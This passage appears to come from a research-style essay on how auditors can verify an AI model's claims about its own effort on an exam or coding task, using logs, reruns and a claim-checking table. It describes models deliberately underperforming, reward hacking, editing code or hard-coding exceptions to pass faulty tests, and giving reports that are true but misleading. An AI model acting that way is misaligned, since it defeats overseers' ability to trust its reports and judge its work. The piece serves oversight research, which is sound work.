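| sources opened | "I read the formula sheet and both pages of instructions in full." | Look in the file-access log for the files and the lines it returned. |
| tests run | "I checked 35 of my answers by substituting them back into the equations." | Find the 35 checks in the transcript and redo a random few. |
| steps skipped | "I left questions 61 to 100 blank. I skipped nothing else on the list of steps." | Compare the answer sheet and transcript with the list, which the auditor wrote before the exam. |
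| budget used | "I used 3,000 of the 50,000 tokens." | Read the service's own usage count. |
| expected score on a rerun | "With the same questions and the full budget, I would average between 38 and 46." | Run the exam ten times and compare the average. |

If the model's statements about blank questions and unused tokens are true, they are strong evidence that it did not make a full effort. The auditor can reach that conclusion without the model confessing to bad faith or judging itself.

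The words "I skipped nothing else" make the account false if the model skipped even one step it didn't list. Without them, leaving out a skipped step would be an omission, not a false statement. The list has to be specific for this to work, since whether a model skipped "careful thought" is always open to dispute.

The checks need the full record of a run, because the finished work often doesn't reveal cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had two language models label runs for reward hacking. Both found it in 681 runs, but in 272 of these (40 percent), neither classed the hack as directly visible in the submitted code. Because the checks depend on the record, it should come from a program that the model can't write to.

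The prediction is the only item that concerns what the model could have done, and it takes the most care to check. If each answer varies independently, a score of about 42 will vary by roughly 5 points from run to run by chance, but an average of ten runs will vary by only about 1.6. An average of 71 would therefore refute the prediction. The model may have misjudged its ability, so a wrong prediction doesn't prove that it lied. A model that deliberately underperforms can predict 42 and then hold back again to score 42, so an accurate prediction proves even less. The auditor should run at least some of the repeats without any penalty for a high score, or after training on a solved example, and tell the model beforehand that the prediction covers those conditions too.

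### When every item is true and the work is poor

A model could satisfy this kind of list and still do bad work. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its code to suit the faulty test, then correctly reported that "all five tests pass." The exam model can read every file, attempt all 100 questions, use all 50,000 tokens and check each answer in a way that doesn't catch mistakes.

Suppose a question says that a college has six times as many students as professors, and 70 people altogether, and asks for the number of students. The model reverses the relationship, writing six professors for each student, and gets 10 students and 60 professors instead of 60 students and 10 professors. It then substitutes its numbers into its equations. They add up to 70, and 60 is six times 10, so the check passes. The statement "I checked this answer by substitution" is true, but the check could not catch the error because it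 used the same reversed equation.

The auditor can ask for items that depend more on quality, such as how many answers the checks changed. The model got 18 of its 60 answers wrong. If its 35 checks covered many of those 18 and changed none of them, the checks were of little use. For software, Ozer and Nti recommend testing against the specification with tests the agent hasn't seen, but they didn't try this. In one of their tasks, Gemini wrote an exception for the exact input in the faulty test and handled every other input correctly, so unseen tests would expose the exception only if they included that input. For the exam, a mathematician could look at how the model set up ten randomly chosen problems. Each of these takes some extra work, and a model that knows which items count may learn to produce good numbers for those and neglect everything else.

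When a model says "I did my best," part of that claim corresponds to no item on its list. The model may have thought of a better method and never written it down, or read the college question correctly and reversed the equation on purpose. It can deny both, but the transcript would look the same either way. An exam's answer key at least shows that the result was wrong, but a software security review has no such key. The model's list can show that it opened every file and ran every test, but not whether a more determined review would have found another flaw.
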